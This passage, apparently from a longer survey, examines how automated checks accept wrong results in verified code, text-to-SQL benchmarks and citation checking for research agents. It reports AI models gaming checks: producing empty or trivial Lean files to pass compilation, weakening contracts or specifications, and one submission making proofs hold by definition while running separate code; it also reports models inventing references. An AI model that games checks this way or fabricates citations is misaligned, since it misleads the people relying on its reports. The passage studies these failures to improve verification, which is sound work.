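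The pass rate on the tests was 6.5 to 14 percentage points lower for programs with a postcondition than for programs without one. The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, so this doesn't show that postconditions caused the lower pass rate.

For the third property, the researchers used their own pipeline, VCG, which rejects any component whose contract doesn't refer to the specification. VCG also runs the examples in the problem description. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed them on another, VeriContest. Some of these failures may have other causes, such as faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

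VeriContest also has a more direct check, Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on results already known to be right or wrong. For `MaxCorrect`, the wrong result 0 for [5, 3, 7] would expose the weakness. VCG produced 1,316 programs on VeriContest that verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their preconditions and postconditions. In the other 781 cases, the code seems to be right but the contract isn't, so a wrong program could satisfy the same contract. These figures all come from one model, and nobody has yet repeated the measurement with others.

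### Lean files that compile without the theorem

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a theorem from a paper into Lean. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a system meant to judge whether a mathematics paper's results are new. A language model first translates each theorem into Lean, and the system originally accepted any translation that compiled. Porto found five ways for a file to compile without stating the intended theorem, and each new safeguard still let the next kind of failure through.

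In the first run, all five files were empty, and an empty file contains no errors. Porto then required at least one substantive declaration, such as a definition or a theorem. The model met that requirement with `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is a whole number that equals the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions, but the model's definition contains nothing about triangles or areas.

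After Porto changed the prompt to discourage trivial definitions, the model defined congruent numbers correctly for the same paper but left out the theorem. Another file had a supporting definition that contained `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a missing piece with only a warning. Porto's experiments on real papers needed only the statements of theorems, so a `sorry` in place of a proof did no harm, but a `sorry` in a definition leaves the term undefined. The last file concerned a theorem of the form "A holds if and only if B". It stated one direction correctly and omitted the other.

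A program can easily detect an empty file, and it can search definitions for `sorry`. But somebody has to compare the file with the paper to notice that half of an equivalence is missing. Porto concludes that no automatic test can replace this comparison. A second language model would probably catch some omissions, but its verdict would also need checking.

When Porto compared seven compiled translations with the original theorems by hand, four were faithful. Of the other three, one had a `sorry` in its central definition, one stated only half of an equivalence, and one, from probability theory, replaced the event in question with the set of all possible outcomes, which made the event certain. These counts don't give an error rate. The four faithful translations all came from a group of papers that Porto had also used to choose the model, and Porto leaves open how common such failures are.

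### Certifying that a contract is incomplete

A wrong program that satisfies a contract is the clearest evidence of what the contract lacks. In the Verus study introduced earlier, Agrawal set four conditions for accepting such a program as a certificate. The study used 12 competition problems and removed one meaningful postcondition from each contract. A candidate program then had to:

1. verify against the weakened contract;
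2. fail to verify once the missing postcondition is back;
3. compile and run;
4. give a wrong answer on at least one official test case.

The `Find` method shows why all four matter. A method that always returns the length of the array verifies without the last postcondition and fails with it. That failure alone wouldn't prove the method wrong, because verifiers such as Boogie sometimes fail to verify correct programs. So the method must also run and give a wrong answer. Given the array [5, 3, 7] and the value 3, it returns 3 instead of the correct position, 1.

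Agrawal gave four language models three attempts per search to find such programs. When the attempts were independent and without feedback, 85 of 144 searches (59.0%) produced a certificate. When the model saw compiler, verifier and test results for its previous attempt, only 39 of 144 (27.1%) did, although the prompt still asked for a wrong program. In a control, the model saw its previous attempt but every feedback field read "not evaluated", and 71 of 144 searches (49.3%) succeeded. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the content of the feedback.

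One plausible explanation is that a list of failed tests pushes a model towards the right answer even when the task is to find a wrong one, though Agrawal doesn't claim to have found the mechanism. Syntax errors were more common with feedback, but a 27-point gap remained after a program repaired many of them. The effect did not reproduce in Dafny or Lean, where results were slightly better with feedback, so its size may be specific to these small Verus tasks.

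More generally, a program that verifies but fails a test is worth keeping because it shows that the contract needs another clause. Coding systems usually discard or repair any candidate that fails a test. If the candidate had already verified, this leaves a better program but the same weak contract, and the next program written against that contract can make the same mistake.

Agrawal tested the effect of leaving out a postcondition on 16 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing three programs for each. Of the 48 programs, 42 verified against the weakened contracts, but only 14 still verified after Agrawal restored the missing postcondition. A model then repaired the contracts using certificates from searches without feedback, and Sonnet wrote new programs against the repaired versions. Of 48 new programs, 37 succeeded in one run and 39 in another. Only 30 succeeded when the wrong programs used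 for the repair came from searches with feedback, some of which produced no certificate. With the original, complete contracts, 44 succeeded. However, these contracts were deliberately weakened, and in practice nobody has the missing clause needed for the certificate's second condition.

### Comparing the specification with a fixed copy

A model that writes both code and proof can also weaken a sound contract by deleting a difficult postcondition or adding a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, and the verifier will accept the result. Ma and colleagues, who trained models to write verified programs, prevent this by extracting the specification from each submission and requiring it to match exactly the one the model received. They separately check for commands that make the verifier assume a fact without proof.

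A submission fails a check if it changes the specification or relies on an unproved assumption, even if the verifier accepts it. Its score starts as the weighted share of proof obligations it meets, from 0 to 1. It loses 1 point for a changed specification and 3 for an unproved assumption, and it gains 2 if it verifies and passes both checks.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
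| Proves only part, with the specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies after changing the specification | -1 to 0 |
| Never submits | -1.5 |
| Assumes what it should have proved | -2 or less |

An honest partial proof thus always scores at least as well as a complete proof of an altered statement. After training, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters verified 93.5% of unseen code-writing tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, up from 66.1%. These rates count only submissions that also passed the checks. The improvement reflects the whole training method, which included partial credit and a second model specialised in proofs. In a comparison run with a pass-or-fail reward, the model reached 71.0%, but that reward also required an honest proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the specification check's effect.

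Even when the specification is unchanged, the proof may also not cover the code people will run. In another experiment, the model had to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified by writing a patch for the real project and, separately, a Nagini program capturing the required behaviour. With help from the second model, which specialised in proofs, at best 88.1% of the Nagini programs verified with the specification intact, and at best 72.5% of the patches passed the project's withheld tests.

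*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case found while building a benchmark of 43 Lean projects. The benchmark's grader puts an agent's work into a fresh copy of the project, which undoes any change to the specifications. One submission for a shortest-path library defined the cost function to return whatever number satisfies the specification, if one exists. Lean allows such a definition in proofs even though no computer can run it. The submission then attached an ordinary path-finding algorithm for Lean to run in its place.

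Every proof of optimality followed directly from the definition, and none was about the algorithm. The algorithm matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so it appeared to work, and testing would not have exposed the substitution. The grader now rejects any implementation that uses this feature of Lean.

### Proving that a specification is faulty

A fixed specification can be wrong. People reviewed all 2,705 specifications in Vero's 43 projects by hand. During the benchmark's development, agents could also submit a machine-checked proof of a fault in them. Such a proof takes one of three forms. In the formulas, S is a specification, *ref* is the project's reference code, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∃ means "there exists".

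| What the agent proves | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference code violates at least one specification | ¬(S₁(*ref*) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(*ref*)) | Combining two bit sequences must preserve the length of the first, but the reference code cuts the result to the shorter one |
| No code can satisfy a given specification | ¬∃ *code*: S(*code*) | A strictly ordered list must have no duplicates under any comparison function, including one that always gives the same answer |
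| No code can satisfy several specifications together, though each is satisfiable alone | ¬∃ *code*: S₁(*code*) ∧ … ∧ Sₖ(*code*) | One specification requires a text decoder to recognise the character "=" as padding, and another requires it to reject "=" |

The agents' proofs exposed 38 confirmed defects in 9 of the 43 projects, affecting about 1.4% of the specifications. Eighteen came from mistranslated definitions or behaviour and 17 from missing conditions, such as the requirement that two bit sequences have the same length. Some defects shared a root cause, so there were fewer than 38 independent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. Ye and colleagues checked every finding against the original software and repaired all 38. One of their initial repairs was wrong, and the second agent caught the error.

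These proofs are good evidence of specifications that require too much or contradict each other, but they can't reveal one that requires too little. Applied to `MaxCorrect`, the audit would show that a correct method violates the predicate on [-5, -3]. The author might then add a precondition that the list is non-empty and contains no negative numbers. With that precondition, both the correct method and the method that always returns 0 would satisfy the contract, and the audit would report no further problems.

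Another Vero project lacks a requirement for speed. It assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to reason about. Three of the four agent configurations replaced it with code that tries every possible assignment. They proved that this code meets all 19 specifications, and its answers are right, but with 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 billion billion assignments to try. Ye and colleagues consider the substitution legitimate because it meets every written requirement, but they note that the code would be unusable in production, so for a user with 20 workers it is an accepted error.

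Somebody therefore has to read the specification and judge whether it states what the user meant. People make mistakes at this too, as when Vero's manual reviewers missed the contradiction about "=". This is one reason to audit a random sample of accepted proofs. Specifications for real software are also long. Ma and colleagues report a median of 117 lines in SWE-Proof, the benchmark built from SWE-bench issues, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. Reviewers can run a postcondition on sample results to help them see what it allows, but somebody has to supply wrong results and know that they are wrong.

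## SQL queries that run but answer a different question

People who want an answer from a database usually supply one English sentence, which is less precise than a formal contract. A text-to-SQL system takes that question and the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, and returns an SQL query whose result should answer the question. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?", where the system has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into a filter on a column called `year`. Many users don't know SQL, so they see a number but can't judge the query that produced it.

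### From parsing to matching a reference

Automated checks first test whether a SQL query parses, then whether it executes, which rules out columns that don't exist. A query that counts the orders from 2022 can pass both checks even if the user asked for something else.

Some systems also check that the query returns rows. This catches a misspelled filter such as `country = 'Chnia'` if the query lists customers. If the query counts customers, the database returns one row containing 0, so the check passes. The check can also reject a correct query, because an empty list is the right answer when no customer matches.

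A stricter check compares the query with a reference, a query that a person has written for the same question. The best-known collections of such pairs are Spider, with 10,181 questions about 200 databases, and BIRD, with 12,751 questions about 95 larger ones. Researchers compare the generated query Q̂ᵢ with the reference Qᵢ in two main ways:

exact match = (1/N) Σ 1[Q̂ᵢ = Qᵢ]

execution accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Q̂ᵢ, Dᵢ) = f(Qᵢ, Dᵢ)]

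Here N is the number of questions, Dᵢ is the database for question i, f(Q, D) is the result of running query Q on database D, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Exact match compares the text of the queries, so it rejects `dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1` if the reference lists the same two conditions in the opposite order. Execution accuracy, which most benchmarks now use, compares only the results, so it accepts either order.

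### An order with two shipments

Suppose a shop has two orders, A for 100 and B for 50, and a user asks for the total value of all orders. The first query below is right and the second is wrong:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;

SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

A join produces one row for every matching pair of an order and a shipment. If the shop sent A in two parcels, the joined table looks like this:

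| Order | Amount | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| A | 100 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 3 |

The second query adds up the amounts and returns 250 instead of 150. Whether execution accuracy exposes the mistake depends on the data in the test database:

| Test database | Right total | Query with the join | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment for each order | 150 | 150 | accepts |
| Two shipments for A, one for B | 150 | 250 | rejects |
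| The same, plus order C for 100, not yet shipped | 250 | 250 | accepts |

In the last database, the join counts A twice and leaves out C, which has no matching shipment. These errors cancel out, so a more varied database doesn't always expose the faulty join.

`SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` repairs the query only for some data, because it adds each different amount once. It returns the right total, 150, on the second database, but if the shop had two separate orders for 100, it would count only one of them.

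### Wrong queries that match, and right queries that don't

Test databases often contain too little variety to expose an error. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that should list only employees who earn more than 50,000 but lacks the salary condition. The query passes if every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. The problem is more extreme when the reference query returns no rows, because any wrong query that also returns no rows will match it, even if it is unrelated to the question.

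A question in the BIRD benchmark asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counts the rows that have a city, whereas a correct query counts the different cities. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that both give the same answer for Orange County, where no city appears twice. The reference query would be wrong for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 different cities. Execution accuracy compares only the queries' results, so for Orange County it accepts a correct query but would also accept one that repeated the reference's mistake.

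Requiring a query's result to match the reference result exactly also rejects many useful answers. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) mentions answers that give names instead of id numbers, or 0.83 instead of 83%. The exact-match test marked 54.2% of the answers to BIRD questions correct. GPT-5.4, given the question, the reference and both results, graded 1,105 of 1,515 (73%) as correct. GPT-5.4 makes mistakes too, so the true share is uncertain, but the difference is large.

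Automated checks can also wrongly reject a query because its columns are in a different order or because it returns an extra one. *Both Ends Count!* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) treats an extra column as harmless because an experienced user can delete it, whereas rerunning the query on a very large database costs money. The paper proposes giving partial credit equal to the share of returned columns that the user needed, so a query that returns three columns when the user needed two gets two thirds. A query that omits a needed column gets no credit. Neither does one that returns the wrong number of rows, an error users may not notice.

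Some questions have several right answers. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, list rival queries for questions about a small table of people:

| Question | Possible queries | When they differ |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first name of the oldest person? | Everyone with the highest age, or the first row after sorting by age | Two people share the highest age |
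| What ages do people have? | Every age, or each different age once | Two people have the same age |
| Get me the first names of inactive people | `active != 'T'`, or `active = 'F'` | Somebody has the status 'S', for suspended |

When a question has two readings, a benchmark with one reference query accepts one and rejects the other if they return different results on the test data. Its designers can loosen the comparison, for example by ignoring duplicate rows. A correct query that lists an age twice then passes, but so does a query that returns duplicates when the user asked for a list without them. Renggli and colleagues point out that the same rule applies to every question, whatever its wording requires.

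### Why equivalence is hard to decide

In database theory, two queries are equivalent if they return the same results on every valid database for the schema, which is a stricter standard than matching results on the databases tested. A single database with two shipments for one order proves that the shop's two queries are not equivalent, but testing can't prove equivalence, however many databases the queries agree on.

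No algorithm can determine, for every pair of SQL queries, whether they always return the same results. In 1950, the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. SQL can express such formulas, and a database is a finite structure, so no algorithm can determine for every query whether it could ever return a row. A perfect equivalence checker could determine this by comparing the query with one that never returns a row, so no such checker can exist.

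As with programs, tools can still decide many particular cases. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal methods to search for a database on which the generated query and the reference give different results. For the shop's queries, that could be a database with one order and two shipments. However, the schema may not record every rule that a valid database must follow. If the shop always sends each order in one parcel but the schema doesn't include that rule, the search reports a difference that can never occur in practice. Distilled test suites are a less formal method that compares the queries on databases built to expose mistakes.

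Even a perfect equivalence checker would show only that a query is equivalent to the reference query. *SpotIt* found many incorrect reference queries, so a system that answered every question correctly would still lose points.

### Wrong references in BIRD and Spider

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited two benchmarks using an AI agent, which tested each reference query by running its own queries on the database and then wrote a report on it. SQL experts reviewed every case the agent flagged, then looked for further errors of the same types. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand and summarised earlier audits, including one by Yang and colleagues and another called *NL2SQL-BUGs*.

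| Audit | Benchmark | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *NL2SQL-BUGs* | BIRD development set | 6.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD development set, 200 questions | 34% |
| Yang and colleagues | BIRD development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 questions from the development set | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Spider test set | 37.7% |
| Jin and Zhu | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 questions with public references | 62.8% |

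Spider 2.0-Snow is a newer and much harder benchmark than the original Spider, so its figure says nothing about the older one.

The shares vary so much partly because the auditors counted different things. Jin and Zhu include ambiguous questions and misleading hints as well as faulty SQL. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, and its hint equates this with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Two other reference queries are wrong under any reading of the question. In one, from Spider 2.0-Snow, the annotators swapped latitude and longitude. The other, which Alrashed's team found in the KaggleDBQA benchmark, filters for New York when the question is about North Carolina.

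Estimates of how many references are faulty also depend on how the faults are searched for. Alrashed and colleagues inspected a sample of the references that their own checker had rejected. They estimate that 349 of BIRD's references are faulty (99% confidence interval 202 to 467), or about 23% of the 1,534 questions in its development set. This is a lower bound because they didn't inspect references that the checker had accepted. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports 27 probable bugs among the 106 references for BIRD's financial database, including one that returns the youngest person for a question about the oldest. Together, the hand checks make it likely that at least a quarter of BIRD's development questions have a serious fault, though the exact share depends on how strictly ambiguity is judged.

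The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025 after a review by doctoral students and engineers. Of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their sample, 47 remained unchanged.

To measure how errors in the BIRD benchmark affect scores, Jin and Zhu corrected 100 of its questions and ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions. The agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original scores, and some agents moved up or down nine places in the ranking. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

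Noise doesn't explain most of the change in rankings, although a sample of 100 questions does give noisy rankings. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions correlated strongly with the ranking on the full development set (0.85, where 1 means the same order), but the correlation was only 0.32 after the corrections. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer input rather than fairer grading, because the corrections also covered the questions and hints the agents read.

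Zhou and colleagues used an automated auditor to estimate error rates of about 37% for BIRD's whole development set and 27% for Spider's. The auditor has four language models from different providers answer each question. If their results agree with each other but differ from the reference, the reference is suspect. If each model were right 65% of the time and they erred independently, all four would be wrong only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because all four read the same question and hint, and the "K-12" hint could mislead them all. The auditor also checks other signals, such as whether the query for a "how many" question counts. On 298 questions with hand-checked labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.92, a measure that combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of errors it found.

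With an error rate of 37%, one system must outscore another by more than about five percentage points on BIRD's development set before we can call it better with 95% confidence. The leading systems are one to three points apart, and the first can't be reliably distinguished from the next twenty.

Leading systems nevertheless score above 80% on BIRD. If a third of the references returned wrong results, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 67%. Some faulty references still return the right result on BIRD's own data, as with Orange County. Systems that follow a misleading hint also reproduce the reference's mistake and get credit for it. Outsiders can't check how much each of these effects raises leaderboard scores because the test set is hidden, but a high score probably includes some wrong answers that match wrong references.

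### Asking a language model whether two queries are equivalent

A language model can compare a query with the reference query and ignore differences that don't matter to the user. Zeng and colleagues built a tool that does this for business data. It first compares the text of the queries, which settles the easy cases without a model. GPT-4 then evaluates each remaining case three times. If the verdicts differ, the tool may run GPT-4 twice more and use the majority verdict.

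On pairs of queries that people had labelled, the judge was right 95% of the time when it called a pair equivalent, but only 64% of the time when it called a pair different. The published rates imply that 11 pairs were really different and that the judge accepted 2 of them as equivalent. Eleven pairs are too few for a reliable estimate of how often it accepts errors.

A larger test used 80 pairs of equivalent queries and 80 pairs of non-equivalent queries, written to cover common SQL patterns. The researchers then improved the judge by rewriting nested queries as joins and by having the model simulate running both queries on a small database.

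| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs accepted | 61.25% | 95% |
| Different pairs accepted | 10% | 16.25% |
| Ratio of the two (β/α) | 6.1 | 5.8 |

The improved judge rejects far fewer correct queries, but a pass from it is no stronger evidence that a query is correct than it was before. The researchers made the changes after studying the first version's failures on these same pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on new pairs.

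Zeng and colleagues argue that rejecting a useful query can cost a business more than accepting one with a minor flaw. That may be right for a wrong column name, but accepting the shop's join would be a mistake, because the difference looks small and adds 100 to the total.

A judge that checks for equivalence with a reference also inherits the reference's errors. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), the grading software paired a question about the lowest purchasing power with the reference for the lowest inflation, when the correct answer was the country with the highest inflation. The researchers gave their model judges the same reference. This question accounted for 10 of the 30 cases in which the judges and the execution check disagreed.

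### Translating the query back into a question

A deployed system has no reference to compare a query against, because users ask new questions. Alrashed and colleagues tested checks that need only the question, the schema and the query. In the round-trip check, one model translates the query back into an English question without seeing the original. Another model then rates how similar the two questions are from 1 to 5, and the query passes if it scores 4 or 5. If the query has dropped a condition, the new question should lack it too.

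In another check, synthetic execution, a model invents a small database and the answer the question should have on it. The query passes if running it on this database returns that answer. For comparison, a simpler check asked a model whether the query was correct. All the checks used Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged queries for the benchmarks Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA.

| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Right queries rejected | β/α |
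|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model directly | 77.5% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Round trip | 65.8% | 15.8% | 1.3 |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 1.4 |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | 1.9 |

The 64% error detection rate in the paper's abstract requires using all three checks together, which also rejects a third of the correct queries. The round trip alone catches about one error in three. When a text-to-SQL system withheld the answers that the round trip rejected, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.8% on the 82.5% of questions it still answered. With all three checks, its accuracy was 83.1%, but it answered only 59.2% of the questions.

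These rates make the checks look less accurate than they are, because the labels came from execution accuracy and many of the reference queries were wrong. After inspecting a sample by hand, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution accepts about 41% of wrong queries and rejects about 4% of right ones. That raises its β/α to about 2.3, so passing the check is still weak evidence that a query is right. They did not correct the round-trip rates.

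The accepted errors often omitted a requested column or loosened a filter, for example by changing AND to OR. A round trip would probably also miss the double count in the shop's join. A model might translate the query back as "What is the total value of all orders that have shipped?" Comparing that with the original question could catch the added condition, but neither question mentions that A counts twice. Synthetic execution would catch the double count if the invented database happened to contain an order with two shipments.

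### Scoring queries in production without a reference

Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, describe STEF, which doesn't use the schema or run the query at all. A language model extracts the outputs, calculations, filters and groupings that the question requires and compares them with those in the query. It then gives an overall verdict and says how confident it is. The score is

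score = 100 × (filter points + verdict points + bonus)/10 × confidence factor.

Filter points range from 0, if the query applies none of the required filters, to 5, if it applies them all. Verdict points range from 0 for "Incorrect" to 5 for "Correct". A query gets the bonus point if it adds only filters that the company has approved as harmless defaults. The confidence factor is 1 if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.85, and 0.8 or 0.5 at lower confidence.

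A query that omits one of several required filters still gets 3 filter points. If the model rates it correct with high confidence, it scores 80, which STEF classes as "Good" and suitable for low-priority review. The query with the shop's join could score 100, because the user asked for no filters, which leaves nothing for the filter comparison to fail, and joins aren't among the compared features. The model might still mark the query wrong in its overall verdict, but it can't confirm that an order may have several shipments without the schema or the data.

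In production, STEF's judge gave three agents mean scores between 82.1 and 91.3. Arif and Singh say they used developers' judgements to help choose the confidence thresholds, but they don't report how often STEF's verdicts agreed with people's, so its accuracy is unknown. A falling average could still alert a company to a problem, which is the use they intend.

### Business definitions outside the schema

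Suppose an employee placed order B as a test, and the shop's finance department leaves test orders out of its totals. The right answer is now 100, and the simple query that returned 150 is wrong. The department's rule isn't in the question or the schema.

If whoever wrote the reference query also didn't know the rule that excludes test orders, the query passes both execution accuracy and a model's check that it is equivalent to the reference. The round-trip check translates the query back into "What is the total value of all orders?", which matches the original question exactly. In synthetic execution, the model that works out the expected answer is given the same question and schema, so it would include test orders too. Asking four models instead of one doesn't help, because none of them is given the rule.

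STEF lets a company supply its own rules, which can map a word to a column and list acceptable default filters, such as one that hides deleted records. The rules allow these filters but don't require them, so a query that fails to exclude deleted records loses no points unless the question asks to exclude them.

Somebody who knows the business therefore has to write the definition down where both the generator and the check can use it. Some companies keep these definitions in a semantic layer, which Dave and colleagues treat as an important part of production systems. If the layer defines "order value" as the sum over paid, non-test orders, a check can look for those conditions in the query, but it will miss any condition the finance department hasn't shared.

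## Citations that exist but do not support the claim

A cited report is in principle easier to check than the result of an SQL query, because the reader can open the report's sources, while checking the query may require the finance department's definitions. But a deep research agent, an AI system that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds, can attach more than a hundred citations to one report. Hardly anyone opens them all, so developers and benchmark designers automate the checking. The properties that a program can check most easily, such as whether a link works, are also the weakest evidence that the claim is right.

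The most important check is citation support, meaning that the source states or entails the claim attached to it. This check comes after simpler ones and before harder ones.

| Check | How to settle it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | Search the text for a link or reference | The link may be dead or invented |
| The link resolves | Request the page | The page may not be the work that the report names |
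| The bibliographic details match a real work | Look up title, authors and year in a database | The work may be about something else |
| The source is on the subject | Skim the source | It may not contain the claim |
| The source supports the claim | Read the relevant passage | The passage may carry conditions that the claim drops |
| The claim keeps the source's qualifications | Read the source closely, including its methods | Other sources may disagree |
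| The report does not omit contrary evidence | Search for other sources and read them | All the sources may be mistaken |

A program can check whether a citation is present, its link works and its details match a real work. For the remaining checks, such as whether the source supports the claim, a person or a language model has to read the source. To find omitted evidence, they also have to search beyond the sources the report cites.

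A citation can fail an early check and still be good. A dead link may belong to a page that has moved but still supports the claim. A publisher's paywall can also block the program that tests links, causing it to reject a citation that a subscriber could open.

### A 12% fall in a subgroup of 40

Suppose a drug trial reports that symptoms fell by 12% in a subgroup of 40 patients, but that the fall was not statistically significant. A fall of that size could easily occur even if the drug did nothing. A research agent then writes "The drug cuts symptoms by 12%" and cites the trial.

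Suppose a report claims that a drug lowers a health measure by 12%, and cites a trial that found this fall in a subgroup of 40 patients. The link opens the right paper, the title, authors and year match, and the paper discusses the drug and contains the number 12%. The paper still doesn't support the claim, because the claim extends the subgroup's result to everyone who takes the drug and treats a fall that may be due to chance as an effect of the drug. If the trial compared ten subgroups, some would probably show a fall even if the drug did nothing.

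A program that searches the paper for "12%" would accept the claim. A language model that reads the passage should reject it, though a lenient one might treat the missing conditions as a matter of emphasis. The sentence "Symptoms fell by 12% in a subgroup of 40 patients" is harder to judge. The trial supports it, but the sentence leaves out the statistical result, so most readers would conclude that the drug helped those patients.

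Suppose the agent adds that result too, but the report omits two larger trials that found no effect. Every check that compares the sentence with its cited source will pass, but readers will still get the wrong idea of the evidence.

### Dead links and invented references

Invented sources have caused some of the best-known scandals involving AI-written text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Searching a database of court decisions can expose such cases without anyone having to read the argument.

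Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers by ten commercial models and research agents. They requested each page and looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were classed as hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. For OpenAI Deep Research, 10.1% of links failed, but about two thirds of those were stale.

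Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) published the answers with *DeepResearch Bench*, a benchmark of 100 research questions. They gathered the answers in April and May 2025, so some of the stale pages probably still worked when the systems cited them.

Rao and colleagues also put questions from 32 academic and professional fields to three models, two of them newer than the first ten. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, of which 9.4% failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% failed. The failure rate didn't consistently rise with the number of links. Gemini gave the fewest and had the lowest rate, but Claude gave far fewer than GPT-5.1 and had a slightly higher rate. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude's links failed.

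Even these lookups can misclassify links. If a real page disappeared before the archive saved it, its link counts as hallucinated. This can inflate the hallucination rates, so Rao and colleagues aren't justified in calling them lower bounds. Links to websites that block automated requests are also hard to classify. Reddit supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links, and the researchers counted them all as live after opening a sample by hand. If they had counted them all as dead, the model's failure rate would have been 26.7%.

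Models can repair most dead links if they have a tool that tests links. When Rao and colleagues gave the same three models such a tool, the share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most were reachable. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The tool accepts any live page, whether or not the page supports the claim.

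Language models without web search have a more basic problem, because they must produce references from memory. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to write a paragraph with references on each of 144 questions. The researchers then looked up all 17,443 references in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of scholarly work. The table shows the share they could confirm.

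| Model | Plain request | Recent years only | Literature survey | All constraints together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

When the prompt allowed only recent publications, the references were still correctly formatted and almost all had a year in the permitted range, so a check of format and date would have accepted nearly all of them. However, the researchers could confirm only one in eight of Claude's references and one in fifty of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and the paper identifies the fourth model only as Claude Sonnet, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

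To decide whether a reference matched a database entry, Zhao and colleagues computed

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue,

where each part runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match) and the venue is the journal or conference. They counted a reference as existing from 0.85 upwards, as fabricated below 0.60 and as unresolved in between. A reference with the right title, authors and venue but a year that is ten years out scores exactly 0.85, so it passes. With the right title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors, it scores 0.80 and stays unresolved.

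Between 36% and 61% of the references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 existed and 15 remained unclear. The confirmed share therefore slightly understates how many references exist. A correction based on this sample raises the best result from 47.5% to about 52%.

### How FACT scores a report

Agents that search the web usually cite real pages, so benchmarks for them also test whether the cited pages support the claims. DeepResearch Bench does this with a procedure called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts every cited statement and pairs it with the cited web address. If several statements attribute the same fact to the same page, it keeps only one of them. A program then downloads the page's text, and the model labels the statement "support"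 or "not support" depending on whether the text gives enough evidence for it.

FACT turns the verdicts into two scores:

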